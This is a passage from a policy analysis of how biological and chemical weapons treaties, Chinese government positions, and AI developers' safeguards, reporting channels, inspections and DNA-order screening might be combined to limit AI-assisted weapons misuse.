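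The main argument for limits is that publication is permanent, so a developer that underestimates a model cannot correct the mistake. CNAS (2026) also warns that open-weight releases and low prices spread Chinese systems around the world and make other countries dependent on them. That concern is about Chinese influence and would apply equally to models with no biological capabilities. According to Mozilla, the American government considered a ban on Chinese models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban inside the United States would have done little to stop people elsewhere from downloading them.

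Many of the benefits that supporters of publishing weights describe come from models that are far from dangerous. A rule that covered only the most capable general-purpose models and certain biological tools would not affect a cassava model small enough to run on a phone. But it would hurt researchers who study advanced models and countries that cannot afford to build their own. Restricting a tool that designs human viruses is easier to justify than restricting a general-purpose model, because far fewer people need the tool.

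### What treaties could do about a published model

Safeguards on a developer's hosted service do not cover copies of the model that other people run once its weights are published. The treaties' bans and national controls on pathogens, chemicals and equipment still apply, because they do not depend on who runs the model.

No treaty body could remove a published model from every computer that holds a copy, and OPCW inspectors would have little chance of noticing someone using one offline. An international rule would therefore have to apply before publication. If only one country read Article IV of the BWC as requiring tests before publication, its citizens could still download models published in another.

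The leading open-weight models currently come from China and the United States, so an agreement between the two could cover most of the immediate risk. Lewis argues that an agreement on AI without China would have limited value and that each extra participant makes agreement harder. But he sees little willingness in China or Russia to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. A two-country deal would also leave out developers elsewhere, who might publish equally capable models a year or two later, and developing countries could object to it under Article X.

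Lewis also warns that China might negotiate in order to slow American progress. But China would have a commercial reason to resist limits on publishing weights, even if it shared the concern about weapons, because Chinese companies currently lead in open-weight models while the most capable American models are closed.

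## China's case against company-led frameworks, and the replies

China's main official texts on biological and chemical weapons do not discuss AI companies' own safety frameworks, so readers have to piece together its case from statements about arms control, cyberspace and AI in general. Some of the objections below come directly from the Chinese government, while others are inferences from its wider position.

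### What Chinese officials have proposed

China's fullest statement is the arms control white paper that its State Council Information Office published in November 2025. In it, China supports a legally binding protocol to the BWC with an effective verification mechanism, and also a dedicated global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. The white paper does not describe the agency's powers or how it would relate to the protocol.

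In the white paper's chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI, China rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by "certain country blocs", arguing that they cannot replace universally accepted norms or justify sanctions. This passage is about groups of states, and the chapter's discussion of AI concerns military uses, so applying the passage to a framework written by Anthropic or OpenAI stretches its meaning.

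In October 2025, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, gave two relevant speeches to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In the speech on biological and chemical weapons, Shen asked states to carry out both Resolution 1540 and the promises of peaceful cooperation in the biological and chemical weapons conventions, so that controls and access would advance together. In the other, Shen opposed "the house rules of a few countries" in cyberspace and invited states to help set up the World AI Cooperation Organization that China had proposed.

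China's plan for AI governance gives companies a role. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released in Shanghai that July, has 13 points and treats the United Nations as the main channel. It calls for a system of risk testing, shared information about threats, and platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. It also encourages AI companies from all countries to exchange experience on safety. The 2025 plan does not mention biological or chemical weapons. A second plan, released in July 2026 and described in CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), adds that governments should clarify the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI.

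Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun came closest to an official objection in September 2026, when he said that no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions on its own. He was speaking about AI in general, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

### Authority and self-assessment

One objection is that companies have no authority to make rules for states. Guo discussed whether companies' solutions would work, not whether companies had this authority, so the objection is an inference from China's view that legitimate rules come from negotiation between equal states. Shen Bo, who represents China at the OPCW, lists sovereign equality first among the five parts of President Xi's Global Governance Initiative (Shen, March 2026).

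Taken literally, the objection does not apply to company safety frameworks, because a framework governs a company's own products and imposes no obligations on any government. Similarly, a chemical manufacturer can lock up its most dangerous stock without waiting for instructions from the OPCW, and doing so does not create international law.

A stronger version of the objection is that when a company decides how much risk is acceptable, people everywhere bear that risk, and most of them had no say in the decision. The same is true when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. This is a good reason to want international rules as well as company safeguards, but not for companies to wait for those rules, since BWC members have gone more than fifty years without agreeing on how to verify the treaty.

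Another objection is that companies judge themselves. None of the Chinese texts above makes this point directly, though it would fit Guo's remark. Western critics such as Elon Musk make it openly. Outside testing partly answers it, but a Chinese diplomat could fairly point out that there is no known independent assessment of Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

Governments also judge themselves, as they do in their yearly reports under the BWC. Anthropic has published test scores, known errors and the reasons for its decisions, which is more than most governments publish about their biodefence laboratories. China could reply that this is why it wants a verification protocol, and that reply is consistent on biological weapons. It is harder to reconcile with China's position on nuclear weapons, where the white paper defends letting each state choose its own voluntary transparency measures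 according to its own conditions.

### Access and technology denial

The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their models in mainland China, and Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations. Any Chinese complaint about access to biological models in particular is inferred, but the white paper says China officially wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" so that every country can develop and use technology for peaceful purposes.

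The exclusion denies help to legitimate researchers, since a Chinese epidemiologist studying a new strain of flu gets the same refusal as a military laboratory. Companies can answer that they have no way to inspect a foreign laboratory, and that Anthropic has already found a military institution using its models to plan risky virus research. Nationality is still a crude guide to intent. Vetting individual institutions would be fairer, but an American company would struggle to verify a Chinese institution's answers, and the institution might not be free to give them.

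Chinese scientists can also use Chinese models, which are only months behind the American ones on general tests. Excluding them from American models therefore does less harm to honest researchers, but it also adds less security, because a weapons programme can use the Chinese models too.

The Chinese government's most explicit complaint is that safety can be a pretext for denying technology to others. The white paper accuses "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of science in the name of non-proliferation. In March 2026, Shen Bo called on unnamed states to lift their unilateral measures and stop restricting the peaceful use of chemistry. The following month, Guo called American accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

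Guo returned to the theme in September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called on companies to slow development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American national security. Guo replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper efforts to govern AI well, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had made the Chinese argument easier, because a country has some reason to doubt a warning about a technology's dangers when the person giving it also says that country must not get ahead.

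People with mixed motives can still be right about the danger, and China's own AI Safety Governance Framework contains a similar warning about biological and chemical weapons. A more useful test of a restriction is whom it affects and whether it matches the risk. Anthropic's broad restrictions on biology in Fable 5, for example, also affected American scientists, so they were probably not designed to hold back China. American controls on advanced chips, however, limit Chinese AI whatever its purpose, so concern about biological weapons can explain only a small part of them. China also cites non-proliferation for its controls on drone exports, which are open to the same suspicion.

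### A voice for poorer countries

China's government also argues in the white paper that all states, and developing ones in particular, should take part in making non-proliferation rules, and it links this to access to technology. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told the First Committee in October 2026 that the peaceful use of science and technology was "an inalienable right of all countries under international law". He said China would again propose a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). The Assembly has already adopted the resolution three times.

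China is largely right about representation. A few American companies decide what level of biological capability calls for stronger protection, and most of the government testers who examine their models work for the United States or Britain. A country with few hospitals might suffer more than either of those countries in an engineered epidemic, yet it has no part in these decisions. Companies can consult foreign experts, but this gives the experts no power over whether a model is released.

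Formal equality under the BWC has not given poorer countries much protection either, since the treaty's consensus rule lets one government block what nearly all the others want. Developing countries also have no say over whether a Chinese company publishes a powerful model. China does offer them training, which may help them write better laws but does not give them a vote on any decision. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China has helped run four courses for officials who work on Resolution 1540 in Asia and the Pacific, and held a workshop on the BWC with Laos in 2024.

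China's preferred forums also give less room to people outside government. In his speech on cyberspace, Shen Jian insisted on consensus without exception in the UN's cybersecurity talks and said states should manage other groups' participation so that it did not disrupt discussions. If states negotiated AI rules in the same way, the companies and scientists who understand the models best might have little influence on them.

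### What Chinese developers do

The contrast between treaties and company safeguards is less sharp in Chinese laboratories. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework much like those of American developers. Under it, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger protections and a controlled release, and the developer should suspend development or use of a model that crosses a "red line".

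The laboratory then tested a range of recent models. None crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. American companies have added safeguards for the same reason. The Shanghai framework is harder to follow for a company that publishes its model's weights, because nobody can control the model after that. The laboratory also cannot make other Chinese companies follow the framework.

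Z.AI joined the Seoul commitments, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance of China organised the December commitments, which covered testing and transparency but were much more general than a threshold for biological weapons.

There is less public evidence about what Chinese companies do in practice. In the American tests, GLM-5.2 was less cautious about biology than American models, and the published assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not cover biology. The Future of Life Institute searched for uplift trials in 2025 and found none by DeepSeek, but also none by OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A company may test its models without publishing the results, so the limited evidence does not prove that Chinese developers ignore the danger, but it makes their promises hard to check. China's complaint about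 self-assessment would apply to them at least as strongly.

Chinese arms control specialists also support technical safeguards. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), from the American non-profit NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, which goes further than China's Biosecurity Law. It also calls for experts to write joint standards for overseeing dual-use research, and gives priority to preventing misuse by non-state actors, the same danger that Western officials emphasise. CACDA does not speak for the Chinese government, but it would probably not have signed a statement that the government strongly opposed.

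China also works outside the United Nations. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. China also takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which a limited number of states coordinate their nuclear exports. So despite its objection to rules made by a few countries, China has made exceptions when it was one of them.

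Chinese institutions accept much of what Western developers do, including thresholds, testing and technical safeguards. The two sides disagree mainly about who should turn these practices into international rules.

### Why China prefers agreements between states

China may simply believe that states should make these rules together. Its position is long-standing. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, compared the white paper with those of 1995 and 2005 and found the same support for UN-centred arms control in all three. China wanted a binding BWC protocol in 2001, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the demand in October 2025. China has also accepted inspections under the CWC, and its chemical industry had received more than 540 by March 2026, according to Shen Bo.

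China's record on investigations fits this explanation less well. In 2001 it favoured a protocol that would have made investigations harder to start, and it now argues that the OPCW exceeds its mandate when it identifies who carried out a chemical attack. China therefore seems to accept routine checks more readily than procedures that could lead to an accusation against a particular government. This is still a kind of principle, based on sovereignty, but it is narrower than support for verification in general.

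A second explanation is that the position wins China goodwill among developing countries. Mokry thinks the white paper's emphasis on fairness and access to technology is a deliberate appeal to states that feel marginalised by existing export controls. The position also lets China contrast itself with the United States. Sun told the First Committee that the country had "repeatedly withdrawn from treaties and organizations", in the words of Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). But Mokry points out that little is known about how developing countries see China's arms control policy, and that Chinese-made weapons in African wars may undermine the message. The General Assembly votes show that China's resolution on peaceful uses is popular, but not that popularity is China's only reason for supporting it.

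China's views on export controls have changed in a way that suits its interests. In 2001 it wanted to abolish the Australia Group of mostly Western exporters. In the white paper, China says it maintains contact with the group and encourages it to remain technical and not to interfere with normal trade. China now has a large export control system, so it has more reason to defend a government's right to refuse a sale. But it has not dropped the older idea entirely, and in 2016 it and Pakistan proposed a mechanism under the BWC to deal with both export controls and cooperation.

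The third explanation is that China gives up very little by supporting a protocol while agreement is unlikely. Inspectors could not arrive before the 2030s, and Russia and Iran have raised most of the objections in the latest talks. China can therefore call for verification without preparing any military laboratories for a visit. Strict rules on releasing AI models would hurt China much sooner, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Mokry expects China to be more active in arms control while avoiding limits on its own behaviour.

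But China accepted the CWC's inspections, which were a real burden, so light obligations cannot fully explain its position. However, it accepted them for an industry that wanted to trade with the rest of the world, and China's leaders may see their military biological laboratories very differently.

The three explanations overlap, since a government can believe in a policy that is also popular and requires little sacrifice. China would behave differently under each explanation only if it had to give something up.

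| Situation | If principle matters most | If diplomatic advantage matters most | If low cost matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A BWC protocol comes close to agreement | China accepts visits to its military laboratories | China follows the view of most developing countries | China finds new objections |
| States revise the rules for UN investigations | China makes them easier to start, even against its partners | China backs whatever wins wide support | China seeks a way to block them |
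| China and the United States talk in private | China makes the same proposals as in public | China shows less interest without an audience | China agrees to talk but not to commitments |
| States propose limits on publishing model weights | China accepts them if they bind everyone | China asks for access for developing countries in return | China resists them |

The second of these situations may soon arise. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack at a member state's request, without a Security Council vote. *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 Russia published a statement in which it, China and 16 other states asked for a review of this mechanism. The signatories pointed out that its rules have hardly changed since 1990, apart from some technical appendices revised in 2007. They also promised to hold anyone who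 used such weapons responsible.

The request is reasonable in itself, because methods for identifying pathogens and chemicals have improved greatly since 1990. China has nominated experts and laboratories to the mechanism, and led exercises to test laboratories' skills in 2022 and 2024. But a review could weaken the mechanism. If China proposed faster investigations with better laboratories, that would be good evidence for the first explanation, particularly if Russia objected. If it proposed that the Security Council approve each investigation, it would be seeking a veto over any inquiry into its own conduct or that of its partners.

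China could also provide evidence on its own by inviting foreign experts to one of its military laboratories, on terms like those of the practice visits that other countries held during the protocol talks. It would then be accepting some of the burden of verification before a treaty required it. The United States could make the same offer, but so far each government has mostly asked the other to be more open.

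## Ways to join treaty obligations to developer safeguards

Governments have a legal duty to stop people from making biological and chemical weapons, but the requests those people make to a hosted AI model are visible only to its developer. Because developers cannot search a laboratory or question a foreign government, governments could pass developers' evidence to one another and to treaty bodies. They could also turn treaty duties into rules for companies. Mandatory checks on DNA orders could support both approaches.

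Much of the groundwork comes from unofficial talks. INHR, an organisation based in the United States and Geneva, and the think tank CNAS run a dialogue on military AI with participants from 13 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India. In May 2024 the dialogue added a working group on AI and biology. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 proposals based on the group's discussions, though members took part as individuals and may not agree with all of them. Endorsers include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Concordia AI. Russian support is less certain, because one version lists St Petersburg State University as an endorser and another INHR copy does not.

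The Beijing talks behind the joint statement by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) were also unofficial. Besides DNA screening and technical guardrails, the two organisations want countries to assess new biological risks together. They also agree that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. That was probably easy to agree on, since no industry depends on mirror life, while limits on AI models would cost companies in both countries money.

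### A scientific body that receives test results

BWC members proposed a permanent scientific advisory mechanism in 2022. INHR's group wants that mechanism, or a similar one, to advise members on weapons risks from AI, but does not specify where the experts would get their evidence. Developers' capability evaluations would be an obvious source, because outsiders rarely have access to a model without its safeguards.

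Each developer would send its own government a summary of which tests it ran, whether the model crossed a threshold, and which protections it added. The government would forward the summary to the advisory body. Experts there would compare the companies' results, which is hard to do now because OpenAI and Anthropic use different baselines to measure how much their models help. The experts would then report to all BWC members, most of which have no institute that can test AI models.

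Delegates settled some of the details in August 2026, agreeing that a Review Group would report to member states every year and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation, according to CBW Events. The mechanism could also set up temporary working groups, one of which could study AI. Even a yearly report would be slow for AI, because open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three to eight months. By the time states read about a worrying ability, anyone might be able to download a model that has it.

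The experts would come from countries that accuse one another of running secret weapons programmes. Delegates have long agreed that experts should act as individuals and declare conflicts of interest, but as of August they had not decided what should happen if someone hid one. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has served on such committees, argues that experts take declarations seriously because a false one could ruin their reputation. His argument is convincing for an academic who wants to serve on other committees, but less so for someone whose government has ordered them to hide a connection.

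The scientific body could also fail because of disputes unrelated to science. Delegates have been negotiating it alongside a mechanism for cooperation on peaceful uses, and have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other. A disagreement over sanctions or export refusals could therefore delay both.

Test results can themselves be dangerous, too. A transcript in which a specialist gets good advice from an unprotected model could form part of a guide to making a weapon. A list of the subjects in which a model is strongest would help a weapons programme choose which model to use or steal. Developers might test less or write less down if they expected 189 governments to read the results.

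Sharing less detail would reduce this danger. All member states could see verdicts and rough scores, much of which Anthropic already publishes, while transcripts stayed with the company and its national testers. But experts who saw only a verdict would have to trust the company, and critics of self-assessment already object to that.

INHR's group suggests using harmless proxy experiments, and warns testers not to confirm a danger in the laboratory if doing so would create a dangerous organism. Experts from several countries could watch a company run such a test and judge whether its methods bring out the model's full ability. They would learn little about the model's knowledge of weapons, but they would have a better idea of whether to believe the company's secret results.

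### National laws that oblige developers to test, safeguard and report

Governments can put duties on developers without a new treaty. A government could cite Article IV of the BWC and Resolution 1540 as reasons to make developers test their models, protect them and report serious attempts at misuse, although neither requires states to regulate AI models.

INHR's group recommends most parts of such a law but does not base them on either text. It wants governments to require regular tests for the most dangerous biological abilities and to decide in advance what should happen when a model has them. It suggests compulsory rules where competition stops companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. It also says governments should consider limiting the release of weights for some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. The group cites the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines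 as a useful precedent for codes of conduct.

A national agency would receive the companies' test results and incident reports, and could order a company to fix or withhold a model. The government would show how it was carrying out its duties by describing its rules in its reports to the 1540 Committee and to other BWC members. The American state laws, the EU's AI Act and China's rules for public AI services already include some of these measures.

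The main weakness is uneven coverage, because Resolution 1540 leaves the standard vague. One country might require months of testing while another only asks companies to be careful. A user blocked by strong safeguards on a model from the first country could turn to a model from the second. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a short list of minimum duties, but they would still have to decide what to do when a company in one country reports a user in another.

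### From a flagged account to a foreign government

The following case is invented. An American developer's monitoring system flags an account whose user has asked about a dangerous virus for five weeks. A reviewer finds that the user has hidden their location and written about wanting to kill people. Payment records point to an employee of a small private laboratory in a Chinese city, where the developer does not offer its models.

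Such clear evidence is probably rare. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that Google has reported a single incident in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. Anthropic could not establish the purpose of the research in its own cases.

The developer first has to decide whether to ban the user. A ban stops the conversation, but the user may then switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. If the developer leaves the account open and blocks dangerous answers, it may learn more about the user, but a dangerous answer could get through.

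The law in this design requires a report even when the safeguards worked. The reported conversations may also contain the user's medical questions, colleagues' names or an employer's confidential research. To protect privacy, the law could let the company send a short alert immediately but require a court order before it hands over the rest, except in an emergency. Legislators would also have to set penalties carefully, because a company that can be fined for missing a case but not for reporting an innocent user will report too many users.

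The alert goes to a national contact point, an office that INHR's group recommends every government create to connect security, health and AI agencies. Officials there check whether the laboratory exists, what it has bought, and whether intelligence agencies know of it. These checks strengthen the case but make it harder to share, because a file that includes secret intelligence usually becomes secret too. The office would do better to keep the company's alert separate so that it can still send the alert abroad.

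American officials then have to decide how much to tell China.

| What the United States shares | What China could do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | A private attack goes ahead |
| A warning that names only the city | Watch local suppliers and hospitals | The warning is too vague to find the user |
| The user's name and workplace | Investigate and make an arrest | The user is innocent, or works for a secret state programme that is now on its guard |
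| The full conversations | Judge the evidence for itself | China learns how the company detects misuse and what the model can do |

If the user is acting alone, both governments want to stop the plan. An attack would probably hurt people in China first, and Chinese law already makes the plan a crime. In that case, American officials should share the user's name quickly. If the laboratory secretly works for the state, the alert would mainly help the programme hide better, perhaps by switching to a Chinese model. Officials would often be unable to tell the two cases apart, and a cautious intelligence agency would probably advise against sharing the name.

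The user's rights are also at stake. A novelist, or a virologist making a dark joke, could write some of the same messages. If the United States passed on the name, Chinese police might detain someone because an American reviewer had misread a joke or a piece of fiction. American officials could ask for assurances of fair treatment but could not enforce them.

Chinese officials would have their own doubts about the alert, because they would learn from it that an American company had kept a Chinese scientist's conversations and given them to the American government. They might also read it as an accusation or a pretext for new trade restrictions. Paxton cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival's actions and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. A confidential alert would be easier for China to act on than a public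 one, because nobody would be using it to embarrass the government.

Suppose China replies two weeks later that the laboratory makes animal vaccines and that the employee has been questioned and released. The United States cannot check these claims, but because of the alert it at least knows that China received the warning and answered.

The same difficulties would arise if a Chinese developer reported a user in Ohio. American officials would wonder whether someone in Beijing had edited the conversation, and would be reluctant to send police to a citizen's home based on the report. The design works only if each government is willing to act on some of the other's warnings.

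### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel that could carry such an alert. American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides had constructive exchanges during trade talks shortly before the Washington summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and a separate channel for incidents. Its fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Wu reported that China's one-page statement also gave little detail.

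US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of each government quickly telling the other about a serious incident involving its models. A model breaking into a foreign computer system would clearly count. It is less clear whether a refused request for weapons help would, since the model did what its developer wanted.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the plan with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and warned that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In the invented case, the more likely mistake is that China would dismiss a real warning as a political move.

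The week before President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help in biology, because testers can discuss how to run a test without revealing a model's dangerous answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, but warned that distrust could slow them.

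The known results of the November round are modest. After the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control (republished by Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

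None of these accounts mentions biological or chemical weapons, or indicates that the incident channel is working. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. On his return, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

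Negotiators could make the channel more useful by requiring it to cover one narrow kind of incident: a credible attempt by a non-state actor to get help with a biological or chemical weapon. NTI and CACDA have called the prevention of such misuse a shared priority. Neither government would have to admit anything about its own laboratories, and officials could agree beforehand on what an alert should contain and how soon the other side should answer.

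### Declarations and inspections of AI developers

A more ambitious design would treat AI developers as the CWC treats chemical plants. INHR's group asks governments only to explore international agreements and institutions. Like NTI and CACDA, it has not proposed inspections of AI companies. China has called for a global agency for biological arms control but has not described its powers. The details below are therefore adapted from the CWC's system.

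States would declare every company whose models exceeded an agreed level of capability or computing power. Each declaration would list the company's models, test results, safeguards and plans for publishing weights. Inspectors from a permanent organisation would visit the company, confirm that the model on its computers was the declared one, repeat some of the tests, and check how well the company protected the weights. They would report whether the declaration was accurate.

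The number of visits would be manageable. If 20 companies met the threshold and each received two visits a year, inspectors would make 40 visits, a fifth of the OPCW's industry inspections in 2025. It would be harder to find inspectors who understood both AI and biology and were trusted by all the companies and governments.

Checking a model is also different from checking a factory. Inspectors could calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters, and compare it with the one in the declaration. A match would prove that the company had shown them the declared model, but not that it had no other version. The company could also train the model further the day after the visit, and a government could keep a model for weapons work in an undeclared military data centre.

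Other governments have some chance of noticing an undeclared data centre used to train the largest models, because it needs many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. This does not work for biological design tools, because many are small enough to train without a large data centre. Inspections could also help without catching anyone, because a government might have to move weapons work from a declared company to a secret site, as Rosenberg argued in 2001 about visits to biological sites.

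Companies would worry that an inspector could copy a model's weights, their most valuable asset. To prevent this, inspectors could run tests on the company's own machines and see only the results. They would then have to trust that the machines were running the right model, so stronger protection for company secrets would make the inspection less reliable.

States would also argue over where to set the threshold. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A high computing threshold might mainly affect American companies, while a rule on publishing model weights would heavily affect Chinese ones. Each government would probably argue that the rule affecting the other country's companies was more urgent.

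The American government has ruled out much of this design for now. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology.

### Mandatory checks on DNA orders

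A person who wants to build a virus from an AI-generated design needs DNA or RNA with the right sequence, which most laboratories order from a supplier. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. NTI and CACDA want countries to make screening mandatory in line with their own laws. INHR's group would also cover the makers of desktop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

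When an order arrives, the supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the material. It then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses. Under a mandatory system, the supplier would also report suspicious orders to a national authority, so that a refused customer could not simply go to another company.

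Screening orders is a useful backstop for both treaties and developer safeguards because it does not depend on which model the customer used. A supplier can stop an order even if the design came from an open-weight model running offline. An order also gives officials better evidence than a chatbot conversation would, because it includes a delivery address and a specific sequence.

International rules matter because a customer refused in one country can order from a supplier in another. China's Biosecurity Law does not expressly require screening, although major Chinese suppliers have accepted it voluntarily. Governments would need a common minimum standard and, ideally, a way to warn one another about refused customers. Such warnings would raise the same privacy problems as the invented case, but officials would have less to argue about because a sequence is easier to assess than a person's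 intentions.

Comparing suppliers' records with developers' alerts could greatly reduce the number of people investigators need to check. Suppose developers report 1,000 suspicious accounts in a year and one belongs to someone planning an attack. If the attacker and 2 per cent of the innocent users have also had a DNA order refused, comparing the lists would leave about 21 people to investigate. But the overlap could be larger, because virologists ask alarming questions and order alarming sequences as part of their jobs. If 20 per cent of the innocent users were on both lists, about 200 people would remain. Either way, a government would need legal authority to compare the private records of many people who had done nothing wrong.

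Screening DNA orders would not prevent chemical weapons, which call for controls on precursor chemicals. It would also miss stolen or collected natural pathogens, and a state programme could avoid it by making its own DNA. AI could weaken the sequence check by designing dangerous sequences that look unfamiliar. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did poorly on a test of this, but the test was unreliable and later models may do better. Suppliers will therefore need to keep updating their methods, and checks on the customer will matter more as sequence checks become less dependable.

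### Whether governments would agree

James Lewis thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are politically unrealistic. He argues that an agreement requires leaders to see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis, and to all accept that they must deal with it. He thinks it also requires a small group of participants, so he considers the United Nations the wrong place to start. He would not let company executives take part as equals with states, because that could turn negotiations into academic discussions.

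This argument is now partly out of date. Lewis wrote on 31 August 2026 that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, but within a month the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. The vague results from Shenzhen still support his deeper doubt about whether the two leaders see the same danger. Joint documents by American and Chinese specialists suggest that they agree on much of the danger, but they cannot commit their governments.

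Some of Lewis's claims about the weapons are too strong. He calls biological weapons easy to make but hard to use, and gives only two cases of their use, in a salad bar and a subway car. But Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out the Tokyo subway attack, failed to make a working biological weapon and released sarin, a chemical, instead. Lewis also leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001. He is right that AI does little to make these weapons more predictable. Their unpredictability may discourage governments more than it discourages someone who does not care who gets hurt.

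Lewis's objection is strongest against inspections of AI developers, which would require the United States and China to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable companies. It applies least to national laws and DNA screening, because one country can adopt either without waiting for others. Lewis anticipates this point, arguing that technical guardrails still need every party's consent and that legislation helps only if it makes American proposals more credible. That is true of a worldwide system, but an American law would still affect anyone who used an American model or ordered from an American supplier, which today includes people in many countries.

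He also stresses how difficult it is to verify biological work from a distance. Breweries use some of the same equipment as a weapons plant, and early proposals for controls considered restricting breweries. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. (Lewis describes these as biological weapons, but the American claim concerned a nerve agent.) The bombing is good evidence that remote monitoring can mislead a government. It also supports agreeing on inspections, since a visit might have settled the question before the attack.
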